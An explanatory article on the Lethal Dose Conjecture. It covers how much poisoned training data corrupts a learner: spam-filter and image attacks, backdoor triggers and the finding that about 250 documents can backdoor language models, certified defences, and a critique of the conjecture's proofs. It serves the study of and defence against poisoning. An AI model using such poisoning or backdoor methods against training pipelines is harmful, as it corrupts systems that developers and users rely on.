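# The Lethal Dose Conjecture: how much poisoned data is enough to corrupt a learner

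## What data poisoning is and how a dose is measured

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples so that the trained system behaves in a way that suits the attacker. Researchers built the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to a catalogue of such attacks by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models followed. Much of the worry is that developers collect millions of training examples from web pages and users, too many for anyone to read before training.

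In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. A spam filter illustrates most of the terms in this conjecture.

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes starts from a *training set*, a pile of emails that each carry a label, spam or legitimate. A *learner* is any procedure that turns a training set into a classifier. The SpamBayes learner counts how often each word turns up in the two sorts of mail and gives the word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). The classifier then combines the scores of the words in a new email, the *test input*, and files it as legitimate,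 spam or unsure. If a word appears in a share $s$ of the spam emails in the training set and in a share $h$ of the legitimate ones, its raw score is

$$\frac{s}{s + h}$$

If a spam filter is trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and the word "tender" appears in 100 legitimate emails and 10 spam ones, the word's spam score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 101 junk emails that contain "tender". The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam and includes them when retraining the filter. Each of the 101 is a *poisoned sample*, and together they raise the score of "tender" to 0.52. A rarer word that appears in 10 legitimate emails and one spam email also starts at 0.09, but the same number of poisoned emails containing that word would raise its score to 0.91. The poison does more damage where there is less clean evidence to outweigh it, which is roughly the idea behind the conjecture.

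### Kinds of attack

Nelson and colleagues used this trick in two ways. In the first, they put an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words in their spam emails, so that almost any legitimate email would contain words with spoiled scores. With 101 such emails, 1% of the training set, the filter misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by using it. This is an *indiscriminate attack*, which raises the error on test inputs in general. NIST calls it an availability attack because the victim ends up without a usable system.

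The other version was a *targeted attack*, which aims to change the prediction on one chosen input. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the spam folder, and so fills the attack emails with words the bid will probably contain. They sent 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. A targeted attack is also harder to notice than one that stops the whole filter from working, because the filter's owner may never learn that one email is missing.

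A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, treats backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, but *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a practical difference. A backdoor attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the input at the time of use, but the attack then usually works on any input that carries the trigger. The targeted attacks in the literature mostly aim at a single image.

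The effect of a given amount of poison depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they gave 5% of the images (400) a random wrong label, accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.8 percentage points. When they instead stamped a small white square in the corner of 400 images and labelled them all "0", the classifiers identified between 98.6% and 100% of stamped test images as zeros, a share called the *attack success rate*. Accuracy on ordinary digits changed by less than one point, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack. The two results probably differ because random wrong labels conflict with one another and are outweighed by the clean images, whereas hardly any clean digit has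 a white square in its corner, so almost nothing in the training set contradicts the link between the square and "0".

An indiscriminate attack that uses wrong labels may need a large percentage of them, according to NIST, but a targeted attack can succeed with several copies of the target that have the wrong label. Because wrong labels make targeted attacks this easy, most research on targeted poisoning allows the attacker to make only changes that leave the labels correct.

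The dose also depends on which input the attacker picks. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They chose 100 test photographs of planes and tried to make models misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, by imperceptibly changing 1% of the training photographs. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Test photographs that models trained on clean data had classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack. CIFAR-10 therefore has no single dose, and Wang and colleagues accordingly state their conjecture for one test input at a time.

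### Counting the poison

Wang and colleagues measure an attack by its *attack size*, the number of insertions plus removals that turn the clean training set into the poisoned one. The 101 spam emails are an attack of size 101. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that altering a sample counts twice, because it amounts to removing the old version and inserting the new one. The 400 mislabelled digits are therefore an attack of size 800.

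Many papers instead report a *poison rate*, the poisoned share of the whole training set. The same number of poisoned samples gives a different rate when the training set changes size, so 250 samples are 0.5% of 50,000 examples but 0.0005% of 50 million. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested several image attacks at a fixed poison rate of 1% and varied the size of the training set. Success rates rose for some attacks and fell for others, with no consistent trend. They concluded that the percentage is not useful for comparing attacks across datasets.

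In the spam formula, whether the number of attack emails or their share of the training set matters depends on the word. Suppose the training set is ten times larger, with 100,000 emails, and "tender" is equally common in it. The 101 attack emails now raise the word's score only to 0.17, and the attacker needs 1,010 to get back to 0.52, so the rate is what matters for this word. For a coined word that appears in no clean email, the raw score jumps to 1 with the first attack email, however large the training set. SpamBayes discounts words that appear in only a few emails, but that discount depends on how many emails contain the word, not on their share of the training set. The conjecture's N/n grows in proportion to N, so it is essentially a claim about rate, and it puts the tolerable rate at about 1/n.

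The size of a dose also depends on what is counted. Nelson and colleagues admit that their dictionary emails were very large. With 204 attack emails, 2% of the messages, the poison contained more than six times as many words as all the clean mail combined. The AI company Anthropic makes a similar point about web text, noting that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a training set can make that page bigger.

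Choosing a unit is still a problem for language models because of how developers train them. In *pretraining*, the model reads a huge body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each token serves as the label for the text before it, so a single document supplies hundreds of small training examples. *Post-training* then turns the result into a useful assistant or agent. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open account of a model family by the K2 Team in Abu Dhabi, reports that the largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code and scientific writing, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a stage the team calls mid-training. Post-training consisted of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the outcome,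 and supervised fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations.

An attacker could poison either the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that anyone can publish on the web and that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data. The same poisoned text would make up a share of K2-Horizon's fine-tuning data about 46 times larger than its share of the pretraining data. This gives an attacker who targets fine-tuning a big advantage if success depends on the rate of poisoned data, but little advantage if it depends on the count.

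### How much clean data a task takes

The n in the conjecture is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner gets the test input right with a fixed probability. It measures *data efficiency* and varies greatly between tasks. Levine and Feizi's results show this difference, because they trained many small models on separate slices of a dataset. A model trained on about 50 MNIST digits classified 77% of test digits correctly. A model trained on about 50 CIFAR-10 photographs classified only 23% of test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, and training on 1,000 photographs raised that only to 56%.

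But the learner matters as much as the task. Levine and Feizi also tried a method that learns from all 50,000 photographs before using any labels. With 50 labels, it reached 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This helps only if the attacker can change nothing but the labels. Wang and colleagues got a smaller gain from the much simpler step of training on automatically distorted copies of the photographs as well as the originals. Their models matched the earlier accuracy with half the data.

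For real tasks, n is hard to determine because the conjecture defines it by the best learner that the rules of the task admit, and nobody knows what that learner is. An experiment that succeeds with 1,000 examples doesn't rule out that 500 would be enough, since someone may find a better method. The figures above are also averages over many test images, whereas n is defined for a single image. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a 1 is usually easy to learn and a 6, 8 or 9 takes more data because they look alike.

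Wang and colleagues write their limit as Θ(N/n). The Greek letter theta means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". More exactly, a quantity is Θ(m) if, once m is large, it lies between c·m and C·m for two fixed positive numbers c and C. Altering m labels counts as an attack of size 2m, which is still Θ(m), so the double counting makes no difference to a statement of this kind. Such a statement predicts that doubling the training set doubles the limit, but it gives no absolute numbers. With N = 50,000 and n = 1,000, N/n is 50, but a true limit of 5 or 500 could fit Θ(N/n) equally well.

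### Breaking a system and breaking every possible system

Discussions of poisoning often run together three questions, and the answers can be orders of magnitude apart.

- **How much poison breaks undefended training?** Here a developer trains one model on all the data and takes no precautions. Researchers answer the question by attacking. The 101 dictionary emails are one answer. Another comes from Souly and colleagues, who found 250 documents enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.
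- **How much does a given defence provably survive?** A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. Levine and Feizi's method trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes their majority vote. For at least half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, it guarantees a correct answer against any nine insertions or removals.
- **How much could no defence survive?** This is the *lethal dose*, the attack size beyond which no learner, however clever, can be relied on to get the test input right.

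The conjecture concerns only the lethal dose, so a successful attack on an undefended system is little evidence for or against it. Nelson and colleagues showed this with their own dictionary attack on a spam filter. When they had the filter test each incoming email before training on it and reject any that made its accuracy much worse, the attack lost most of its effect, and the filter could withstand a dose that had ruined it without this precaution. A different attack might still get past the precaution.

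A certificate is stronger evidence because it covers every possible attack up to its stated size. It therefore gives a lower bound on the lethal dose, which must be more than nine for half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that every possible learner would fail at that dose. No number of successful attacks can show this. It takes a mathematical proof, which Wang and colleagues have only for a few simplified tasks.

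## What the conjecture says

Wang and colleagues asked how many poisoned samples make a given task impossible to learn. Informally, they conjecture that the number is about N/n, where N is the size of the training set and n is the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs for an accurate prediction. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, had already shown that learning remains possible when the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the training set, and that it can fail completely when the two grow in proportion. Their result left open what proportion makes learning impossible, which Wang and colleagues put at about 1/n, so it differs from task to task.

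### The formal statement

The formal version concerns classification, where a learner assigns each input one label from a finite set Y. The number of labels, |Y|, is 2 for a simple spam filter and 10 for CIFAR-10. Clean samples are drawn independently from a distribution P over labelled examples, and the learner does not know P. F is the set of learners the task allows. For a given input $x_0$, let $y_0$ be its most likely label under P. The conjecture has two parts.

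1. Let n be the smallest training set size at which some learner f in F satisfies

$$\Pr[f_{D_n}(x_0) = y_0] \ge \tau$$

2. For every training set size N and every learner f in F, there is a map T from training sets to training sets such that

$$\Pr[f_{T(D_N)}(x_0) = y_0] \le \frac{1}{|Y|} \quad \text{while} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[|T(D_N) - D_N|\big] \le \Theta\left(\frac{1}{n}\right) \cdot N$$

The first part defines n. $D_n$ is a clean training set of n random draws, and $f_{D_n}$ is the classifier that f produces from it. τ (tau) is a fixed pass mark, for example 90%. The probability covers both the random choice of training set and any randomness in the learner, since the same learner can succeed with one set of 1,000 photographs and fail with another. A higher pass mark generally means a larger n, so a value of n is meaningful only for a given τ.

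The correct answer for $x_0$ is its most likely label, which may differ from the label one person gave it. If 80% of readers would call a newsletter legitimate and 20% would call it spam, the correct answer is "legitimate".

In the second part, the attack $T$ maps the clean training set to the poisoned one, and $|T(D_N) - D_N|$ is the attack size. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over random draws of the clean training set, so the limit applies to the average attack size, and a particular training set may take more poison than the limit.

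The attack succeeds when the learner labels $x_0$ correctly no more often than random guessing would, which is 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% with two. The contractor presumably wanted the rival's bid to land in the spam folder every time, but under the formal statement the dose is already lethal if the bid lands there half the time.

A defence counts as a learner, so the second part also applies to filtering out suspicious emails and training on the rest. The map can depend on the learner. The defender picks a learner first, and the attacker then designs poison against that learner and that input. Wang and colleagues do not claim that a single poisoned training set would defeat all learners at once.

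### Why one bad sample in n

Wang and colleagues give a simple intuition. Suppose a learner needs n samples to get a basic grasp of a task, and one in every n samples in the training set is poisoned. A random batch of n samples then contains one poisoned sample on average. The chance that it contains at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

which is about 63% for any large n. At a tenth of that poison rate the chance drops to about 10%, and at three times the rate it rises to 95%. So somewhere around 1/n, clean batches go from common to rare.

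N/n can also be thought of as the number of separate batches in the training set, each just big enough to learn from. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) calls this number the data-to-complexity ratio. If n is 1,000, a training set of 50,000 photographs contains 50 such batches. Five poisoned samples leave at least 45 batches clean, but 50 are enough to poison every batch.

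This is only an intuition, because a learner doesn't have to work in batches. It can train on all 50,000 photographs at once, and one bad photograph in 1,000 may do no harm. A stronger reason to expect a limit is that an attacker can make the poisoned training set look like a clean one from a slightly different task, in which $x_0$ has another label. A learner that gets $x_0$ right in one of the two tasks must then get it wrong in the other, however much data it has. A proof would have to show that the attacker can always do this with about N/n changes.

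### What the attacker can do

The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data. This favours the attacker, but a limit on what any defence could survive has to allow for a well-informed one. A real attacker often has to guess, as the contractor guessed the wording of the rival's bid, and may need more than the lethal dose to succeed.

The attacker can remove samples as well as insert them. Many real attackers can't remove samples. For example, someone who publishes a poisoned web page can't delete other people's pages. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, point out that attacks which only insert samples can be much weaker, so the conjecture may overestimate them.

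The formal statement also doesn't restrict what the inserted samples look like. In one experiment, Suya and colleagues poisoned the training data of a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, which raised its error by 2.2 percentage points. When they let the poisoned images have pixel values up to three times the normal maximum, the error rose by 4.4 points. The clean images were the same, so n was too. A real image file can't hold such pixels, but the experiment illustrates that n alone does not determine how much damage a given amount of poison does to a particular learner.

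Finally, the attacker targets one known input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) has nearly the same set-up, with an attacker who sees both the training set and the target before altering a limited share of the samples. But its target is drawn at random, so the theory is about error over many possible targets. Wang and colleagues want a separate lethal dose for each input. They argue that one can compute the average from the separate doses, but not the reverse.

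Using these separate doses to predict the effect of an indiscriminate attack can give wrong answers. Suppose ten photographs each have a lethal dose of 50. If each photograph needs different poison, an attacker who wants to spoil all ten may need 500 samples, and some of the poison meant for one photograph might undo the poison meant for another. Suya and colleagues compare two very different results for CIFAR-10. With 250 poisoned samples, 0.5% of the training set, a certified defence from the original paper could no longer guarantee a correct answer on any test photograph. Yet the best indiscriminate attack they knew of, with 3% poison and no defence, only reduced accuracy from 95% to 81%.

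Neither result gives the true limit, but Suya and colleagues think it unlikely that any attack could reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to zero with 0.5% poison. If they are right, adding up worst cases for single inputs greatly overstates the damage indiscriminate attacks can do.

### Which learners count

The conjecture needs the set F, which Wang and colleagues call the set of *plausible learners*, to exclude learners that don't really learn from the data. For example, a learner that labels every email legitimate, whatever is in the training set, is always right about legitimate emails, needs no training data, and can't be affected by poison. Every input has a constant learner like this that labels it correctly, so if F included them all, n would be zero for every input and there would be no lethal dose.

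For one of their simplified tasks, Wang and colleagues require a plausible learner's probabilities to swap when the labels in the training set are swapped. Suppose the training set labels cats 0 and dogs 1, and for a certain cat photograph a learner answers 0 with probability 70% and 1 with probability 30%. If cats are instead labeled 1 and dogs 0, a plausible learner must answer 1 with probability 70% and 0 with probability 30% for the same photograph. A learner that always answers 0 is therefore not plausible.

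The same condition makes the learner vulnerable to attack. An attacker who swaps the labels produces exactly the training set that an honest person using the opposite convention would have produced, and a plausible learner cannot distinguish the two cases.

Plausible learners may have a lot of prior knowledge about the inputs. A learner that can sort photographs into groups of similar animals passes the test, as long as it learns the names of the groups from the training data. A model that already associates the word "cat" with cats would fail if it kept labeling them "cat" after the swap. Such a model could stay accurate despite a lot of poison, and the conjecture, at least with this version of F, would not cover it. This restriction matters because many classifiers now start from models with broad knowledge of language and images.

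Wang and colleagues define F separately for each task where they attempt a proof. In another task, the swap applies only to training samples identical to $x_0$. In a third, the learner must do better than chance on $x_0$, even with a single training sample, for every possible position of the classes. They give no general way to define F, so nobody knows exactly what it is for CIFAR-10 or a spam filter. This makes the conjecture hard to test outside the simplified tasks. If someone found a learner that tolerated far more than N/n poisoned samples, a defender could reply that the learner was not plausible.

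### What N/n comes to

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues split the 50,000 training photographs into anywhere from 50 parts of 1,000 to 500 parts of 100. If classifying a test photograph correctly needed 1,000 training samples (n = 1,000), a learner could tolerate at most on the order of 50 poisoned samples. If a better learner needed only 200, the limit would be on the order of 250. The table also gives figures for a training set 100 times larger and for a very easy task.

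| Training set size N | Clean samples needed n | Ceiling N/n | Ceiling as a poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 200 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 20% |

With n fixed, a learner given 100 times as much data can tolerate 100 times as many poisoned samples, so the tolerable rate stays at 1/n. A larger training set therefore neither helps nor hurts an attacker who can poison a fixed share of the data, but it puts an attacker limited to 250 samples at a growing disadvantage.

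But n may change as a dataset grows. Suppose a filter must train on ten legitimate emails about tenders to classify a new one correctly. If one email in 100 is about tenders, n is about 1,000, and a training set of 50,000 emails has a ceiling of about 50 poisoned emails. If the training set then grows to 5 million with the addition of emails about other things, the 500 emails about tenders become one in 10,000, n rises to about 100,000, and the ceiling stays at about 50. More data raises the tolerable number of poisoned emails only if it includes more clean evidence about the input under attack.

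The ceilings in the table leave out the unknown constant in Θ, and Suya and colleagues warn that such constants can make a big difference in practice. Because the constant is unknown, no single dataset can refute the conjecture. A clear counterexample would be a series of tasks with increasing n in which plausible learners tolerated 10 times N/n, then 100 times, then 1,000 times, and so on without limit.

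### Does a tiny fraction always suffice?

The conjecture implies that a tiny fraction of bad data can ruin a learner only when the task is hard, meaning that n is large. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, write that the number of poisoned samples a defence can tolerate "can be quite limited", give 0.1% of the dataset or less as an example, and cite the conjecture as theoretical support. This is a fair summary for tasks with an n of 1,000 or more, but under the conjecture, easier tasks can tolerate a larger fraction.

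The ceiling is high for easy tasks. Levine and Feizi found that a model trained on only about 50 MNIST digits classifies most test digits correctly. If 50 training digits are enough to meet the pass mark for a particular test digit, its n is at most 50, and the ceiling for the full training set of 60,000 is at least on the order of 1,200 samples, or 2%. If n were 5, the ceiling would be on the order of 20%.

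The same images can also have a high or a low ceiling depending on the task. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses*, Wang and Feizi trained models on reduced-resolution pictures from ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes. A model trained on a sixteenth of the pictures, about 80,000, named the right class only 11% of the time, but included it in its top 100 guesses 72% of the time. Even with all 1.28 million pictures, their main model named the right class only 53% of the time. So for many of the test pictures, this kind of learner needs roughly the whole training set or more to get the exact class right, which puts N/n at around 1 or below. N/n would be higher for a learner that needed much less data.

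The formal statement sets an upper limit on how much poisoned data a learner can survive, but does not guarantee that any learner can reach that limit. Even if the limit were 20%, every known learner might fail at 1%. The expectation that easy tasks tolerate a lot of poison rests on a separate argument about partition voting, which Wang and colleagues believe comes within a constant factor of the limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner.

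## The cases proved in the original paper, and a gap in the argument

Wang and colleagues give proofs for three simplified tasks and a general argument about telling two distributions apart. The proofs for the two noiseless tasks, bijection uncovering and instance memorization, are correct. The general argument establishes less than the conjecture needs, and so does the proof for Gaussian classes, which relies on it. The stated upper bound fails even for the simple task of working out which side a biased coin favours.

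Proving the ceiling for a task takes two steps. The first is to find an attack that defeats every plausible learner and count the samples it changes. The second is to show that N/n is not far below that count, which means showing that n is small by finding a learner that succeeds with few clean samples. Proving that every learner needs many clean samples doesn't help, because a larger n lowers the ceiling and makes the claim harder to prove.

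### Bijection uncovering

The task is to learn a bijection, which is a one-to-one matching, between k possible inputs and k labels. Every training sample is a randomly picked input with its correct label. Wang and colleagues consider this the easiest kind of classification. A model faces this task when it can already sort photographs perfectly into groups and only has to learn what the groups are called.

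Suppose k is 10. If the training set contains $x_0$, the learner can read off its label. If not, the learner has to guess among the labels it hasn't seen, and it can be certain only if the other nine have all turned up. Wang and colleagues show that its accuracy after n samples is at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2}{k}\right)^n$$

For a pass mark of 90%, this bound gives a minimum of 8 samples, but calculating the probabilities exactly gives 16. For large k, the exact figure is about 2.3k, so n grows in proportion to k.

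If the learner already does no better than chance on $x_0$, the attacker can leave the data alone. Otherwise the learner gives the correct label $y_0$ a probability above 1/k, so some wrong label $y_1$ gets 1/k or less. The attacker swaps these two labels throughout the data. A plausible learner's probabilities for the two labels then swap too, so it outputs $y_0$ with the probability it used to give $y_1$, which is at most 1/k.

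The two labels cover 2N/k samples on average, or 20% of the data when k is 10. With 50,000 training samples the attack relabels about 10,000, while N/n is about 3,100. The ratio between the two never exceeds about five, however large k becomes, so a single constant covers every version of the task. (Wang and colleagues count a relabelled sample once in this proof instead of twice.)

A good learner also comes close to this limit. Suppose it picks the one-to-one matching that agrees with the most training samples. Any matching that gives $x_0$ a different label must also mislabel at least one other input, so the attacker has to overcome the evidence for both correct labels. The learner still labels $x_0$ correctly until the attacker has relabelled about N/k samples, or 10% of the data when k is 10.

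### Instance memorization

Wang and colleagues describe their other noiseless task as the hardest sort of classification. Each of the m inputs has a label that is independent of all the others, as in a list of names and telephone numbers, where knowing 999 of the numbers doesn't help predict the thousandth.

A learner has either seen $x_0$ or has to guess among the k labels, so its accuracy is at most

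$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A learner that memorizes its training set reaches this figure. With 1,000 inputs, ten labels and a pass mark of 90%, n is about 2,200.

The attacker deletes every copy of $x_0$. The remaining data contains no information about its label, so a plausible learner predicts it correctly with probability 1/k. In a training set of 50,000, the attacker must delete about 50 copies, and N/n is about 23. The number of deletions is again about twice N/n, whatever the value of m.

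The attacker doesn't need to delete samples here. Someone who can only insert samples could add 50 copies of $x_0$, all with the same wrong label. The evidence would then be evenly split, and no plausible learner could be right more than half the time.

In both tasks, a small fixed share of the training samples is relevant to $x_0$, and one such sample can determine the answer. If that share is 1 in 1,000, a learner needs a few thousand samples to be likely to see one, and an attacker has to poison about one sample in 1,000.

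### Telling two distributions apart

Wang and colleagues then build a general argument on the idea that poisoned data can look like clean data from a slightly different task. If the two tasks have distributions U and V, a learner that gets $x_0$ right under both must be able to tell U from V, at least implicitly.

The *total variation distance* between U and V measures how different they are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

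$$\delta(U, V) = \max_A |U(A) - V(A)|$$

For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time and one that lands heads 49% of the time, δ is 0.02.

The argument also needs a *coupling*, a way of drawing from both distributions at once so that the two results agree as often as possible. For the coins, we can pick a random number between 0 and 100, and let the first coin land heads if the number is below 51 and the second if it is below 49. Each coin has the right odds on its own, and the two disagree only when the number falls between 49 and 51, which happens 2% of the time. By a standard result called the coupling lemma, any two distributions have a coupling whose results differ with probability exactly δ.

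Wang and colleagues use this to prove two theorems. Theorem 1 concerns clean data. Take n coupled pairs. The chance that any pair disagrees is at most nδ, and if none does, the two datasets are identical and any procedure must treat them alike. So the probability that a procedure answers "U" can differ by at most nδ between the two cases. To make it differ by τ, the procedure needs

$$n \ge \frac{\tau}{\delta}$$

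To identify either coin correctly 90% of the time, a learner must answer "first coin" with probability 0.9 when tossing the first coin and 0.1 when tossing the second, a difference of 0.8. That takes at least 40 tosses.

Theorem 2 turns the coupling into an attack. The attacker replaces the N samples from U, one at a time, with their partners from V. For the coins, the attacker leaves every tail alone and turns each head into a tail with probability 2/51. The result has exactly the same distribution as tosses of the second coin, so no learner can detect the change. On average the attacker alters δN samples.

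So a learner needs at least about 1/δ samples, and an attacker needs at most δN changes. Wang and colleagues present these bounds as consistent with the N/n rule.

### Gaussian classes

Their third task applies the two theorems to data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud, meaning that the points scatter around a centre according to a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. There are k equally common classes, and the learner doesn't know their centres. The best label for $x_0$ is that of the nearest centre. Let $d_1$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest centre and $d_2$ the distance to the second nearest. Everything depends on the gap $d_2 - d_1$, which the proof converts into a total variation distance Δ between two clouds whose centres are that far apart. For small gaps Δ is about 0.4 times the gap, so a gap of 0.1 gives a Δ of about 0.04. (The paper's explicit formula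 for Δ omits a division by two that appears in the lemma it uses, but this changes only the constant.)

The attacker shifts the second-nearest cloud towards $x_0$ by slightly more than the gap, which makes it the nearest. That class has about N/k samples, and by Theorem 2 the attacker needs to alter a share Δ of them, or ΔN/k samples. With two classes and a gap of 0.1, that is 2% of the training set. The poisoned data look like clean data from another legitimate Gaussian task, in which the shifted cloud's label is the correct one for $x_0$. By definition, a plausible learner for this task then has an accuracy of at most 1/k on $x_0$.

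To bound how much clean data is needed, Wang and colleagues imagine the nearest cloud shifted away from $x_0$ by the same distance. A learner that gets $x_0$ right has to tell the original cloud from the shifted one, and only about one sample in k comes from that class. Theorem 1 therefore gives a lower bound on n of order k/Δ, or about 50 in the example. Because k/Δ is the inverse of Δ/k, Wang and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian task matches the conjecture.

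### The missing half

Theorem 1 gives only a lower bound on n. It shows that n is at least τ/δ, so N/n is at most δN/τ. Theorem 2 shows that the lethal dose is at most δN. The conjecture says that the lethal dose is at most about N/n, but this doesn't follow, because upper bounds of roughly δN on both quantities don't show which is larger.

Closing the gap would require showing that a learner can succeed with about 1/δ clean samples. This is easy for bijection uncovering and instance memorization. The paper's lemmas for those tasks also give only a lower bound on n, but a learner that memorizes what it has seen gives the matching upper bound. No learner can succeed with about 1/δ clean samples for close Gaussian classes or the two coins.

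### A noisy coin

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two sides can be. Suppose a task has one input and two labels, and each training label is independently correct with probability 1/2 + γ. The formal statement allows this kind of noise because it defines the correct answer as the most likely label. The best plausible learner takes a majority vote of the labels.

Among n labels, the expected number of correct ones is γn above half, and the standard deviation of that number is about √n/2. The majority is right 90% of the time when γn is 1.28 standard deviations:

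$$\gamma n = 1.28 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{0.41}{\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 0.01, the learner needs about 4,100 labels, roughly a hundred times the minimum of 40 that Theorem 1 gives for the same pair of coins.

Now suppose the training set has 1,000,000 labels. N/n is about 240. About 510,000 labels are correct and 490,000 are wrong, so an attacker has to flip about 10,000 correct labels to produce a tie. The number of correct labels varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 500, so even after 9,000 flips the majority vote is still right about 98% of the time.

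The conjecture limits only the average attack size and requires only that accuracy fall to 50%, so the attacker can leave half of all possible training sets unchanged and overturn the vote in the other half. This brings the average down to about 4,800 flips. Each flip counts twice, so the average attack size is about 9,600, still 40 times N/n.

The Θ could in principle absorb a fixed factor of 40, but the factor here grows as the evidence gets weaker, as the figures for a training set of 100 million labels show.

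| Advantage of the right label, γ | Clean labels needed, n | N/n | Flips needed for a tie | Flips divided by N/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 40 | 2,500,000 | 10,000,000 | 4 |
| 0.01 | about 4,100 | 24,000 | 1,000,000 | 41 |
| 0.001 | about 410,000 | 240 | 100,000 | 410 |

The tolerable dose is about γN, and γ is about 0.64/√n, so tolerance grows as N/√n instead of N/n. Choosing a smaller γ can make the last column of a table like this arbitrarily large, so no constant covers every row. If the constant in the conjecture must hold across tasks, the stated ceiling is false.

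If a defender of the conjecture allowed each task its own constant, the conjecture would add little to the earlier result of Gao and colleagues that learning can fail when poison grows in proportion to the training set. For a single task, n is a fixed number, so Θ(1/n) would mean only "some fixed share of the data". The proofs for bijection uncovering and instance memorization also use one constant for all values of k or m.

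Gaussian classes behave like the coin. With two classes on a line and a gap of 0.1, the best learner compares the class averages and needs about 660 clean samples, far more than the 50 or so that the lemma suggests. The ceiling 1/n is then about 0.15% of the training set. But with enough data, a learner that compares class medians tolerates changes to nearly 2% of the set. With a gap of 0.01, the two figures fall to about 0.0015% and 0.2%, and the ratio between them grows from about 13 to about 130.

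n can be even larger in high dimensions. According to *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), deciding whether a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions is centred on a given point or at a distance α from it requires on the order of √d/α² samples, even when all are clean. A learner faces much the same problem if $x_0$ lies at the centre of its own class, but the lower bound in the Gaussian proof doesn't depend on d. The effect on the lethal dose is less clear, because the number of samples needed to withstand a given share of poison also grows with d.

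The coin example also undermines the claim that partition voting is optimal when each voter is the most data-efficient learner with just enough data. If the million labels are divided into about 240 batches of 4,100, each batch gives the right answer 90% of the time, so the vote is about 220 to 24. The guarantee has to allow for one poisoned sample changing a whole batch's vote, so it covers only about 97 poisoned samples. With a million batches of one label each, every voter is right only 51% of the time, but the guarantee rises to around 10,000 poisoned samples.

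### Why the noiseless tasks escape

The number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart depends on how much a single sample can reveal. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, discuss a coin that never lands heads and one that lands heads with a small probability ε. A single head identifies the second coin with certainty, so on the order of 1/ε tosses are enough. If ε is 1%, 230 tosses of the second coin give a 90% chance of seeing a head. The total variation distance is also 1% between a coin that lands heads 49.5% of the time and one that lands heads 50.5% of the time, but telling these two apart with 90% accuracy takes about 16,000 tosses, because each toss provides only weak evidence.

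The quantity that captures this difference is the *Hellinger divergence*,

$$H^2(p, q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{p(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

which gives extra weight to outcomes that are rare under one distribution and much rarer under the other. It is about 0.01 for the first pair of coins and 0.0001 for the second. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, start from the classical result that the number of clean samples needed is proportional to 1/H². Since H² always lies between δ² and 2δ, n can be anywhere from the order of 1/δ to the order of 1/δ². The noiseless tasks are at the 1/δ end of this range and the noisy coin is at the other.

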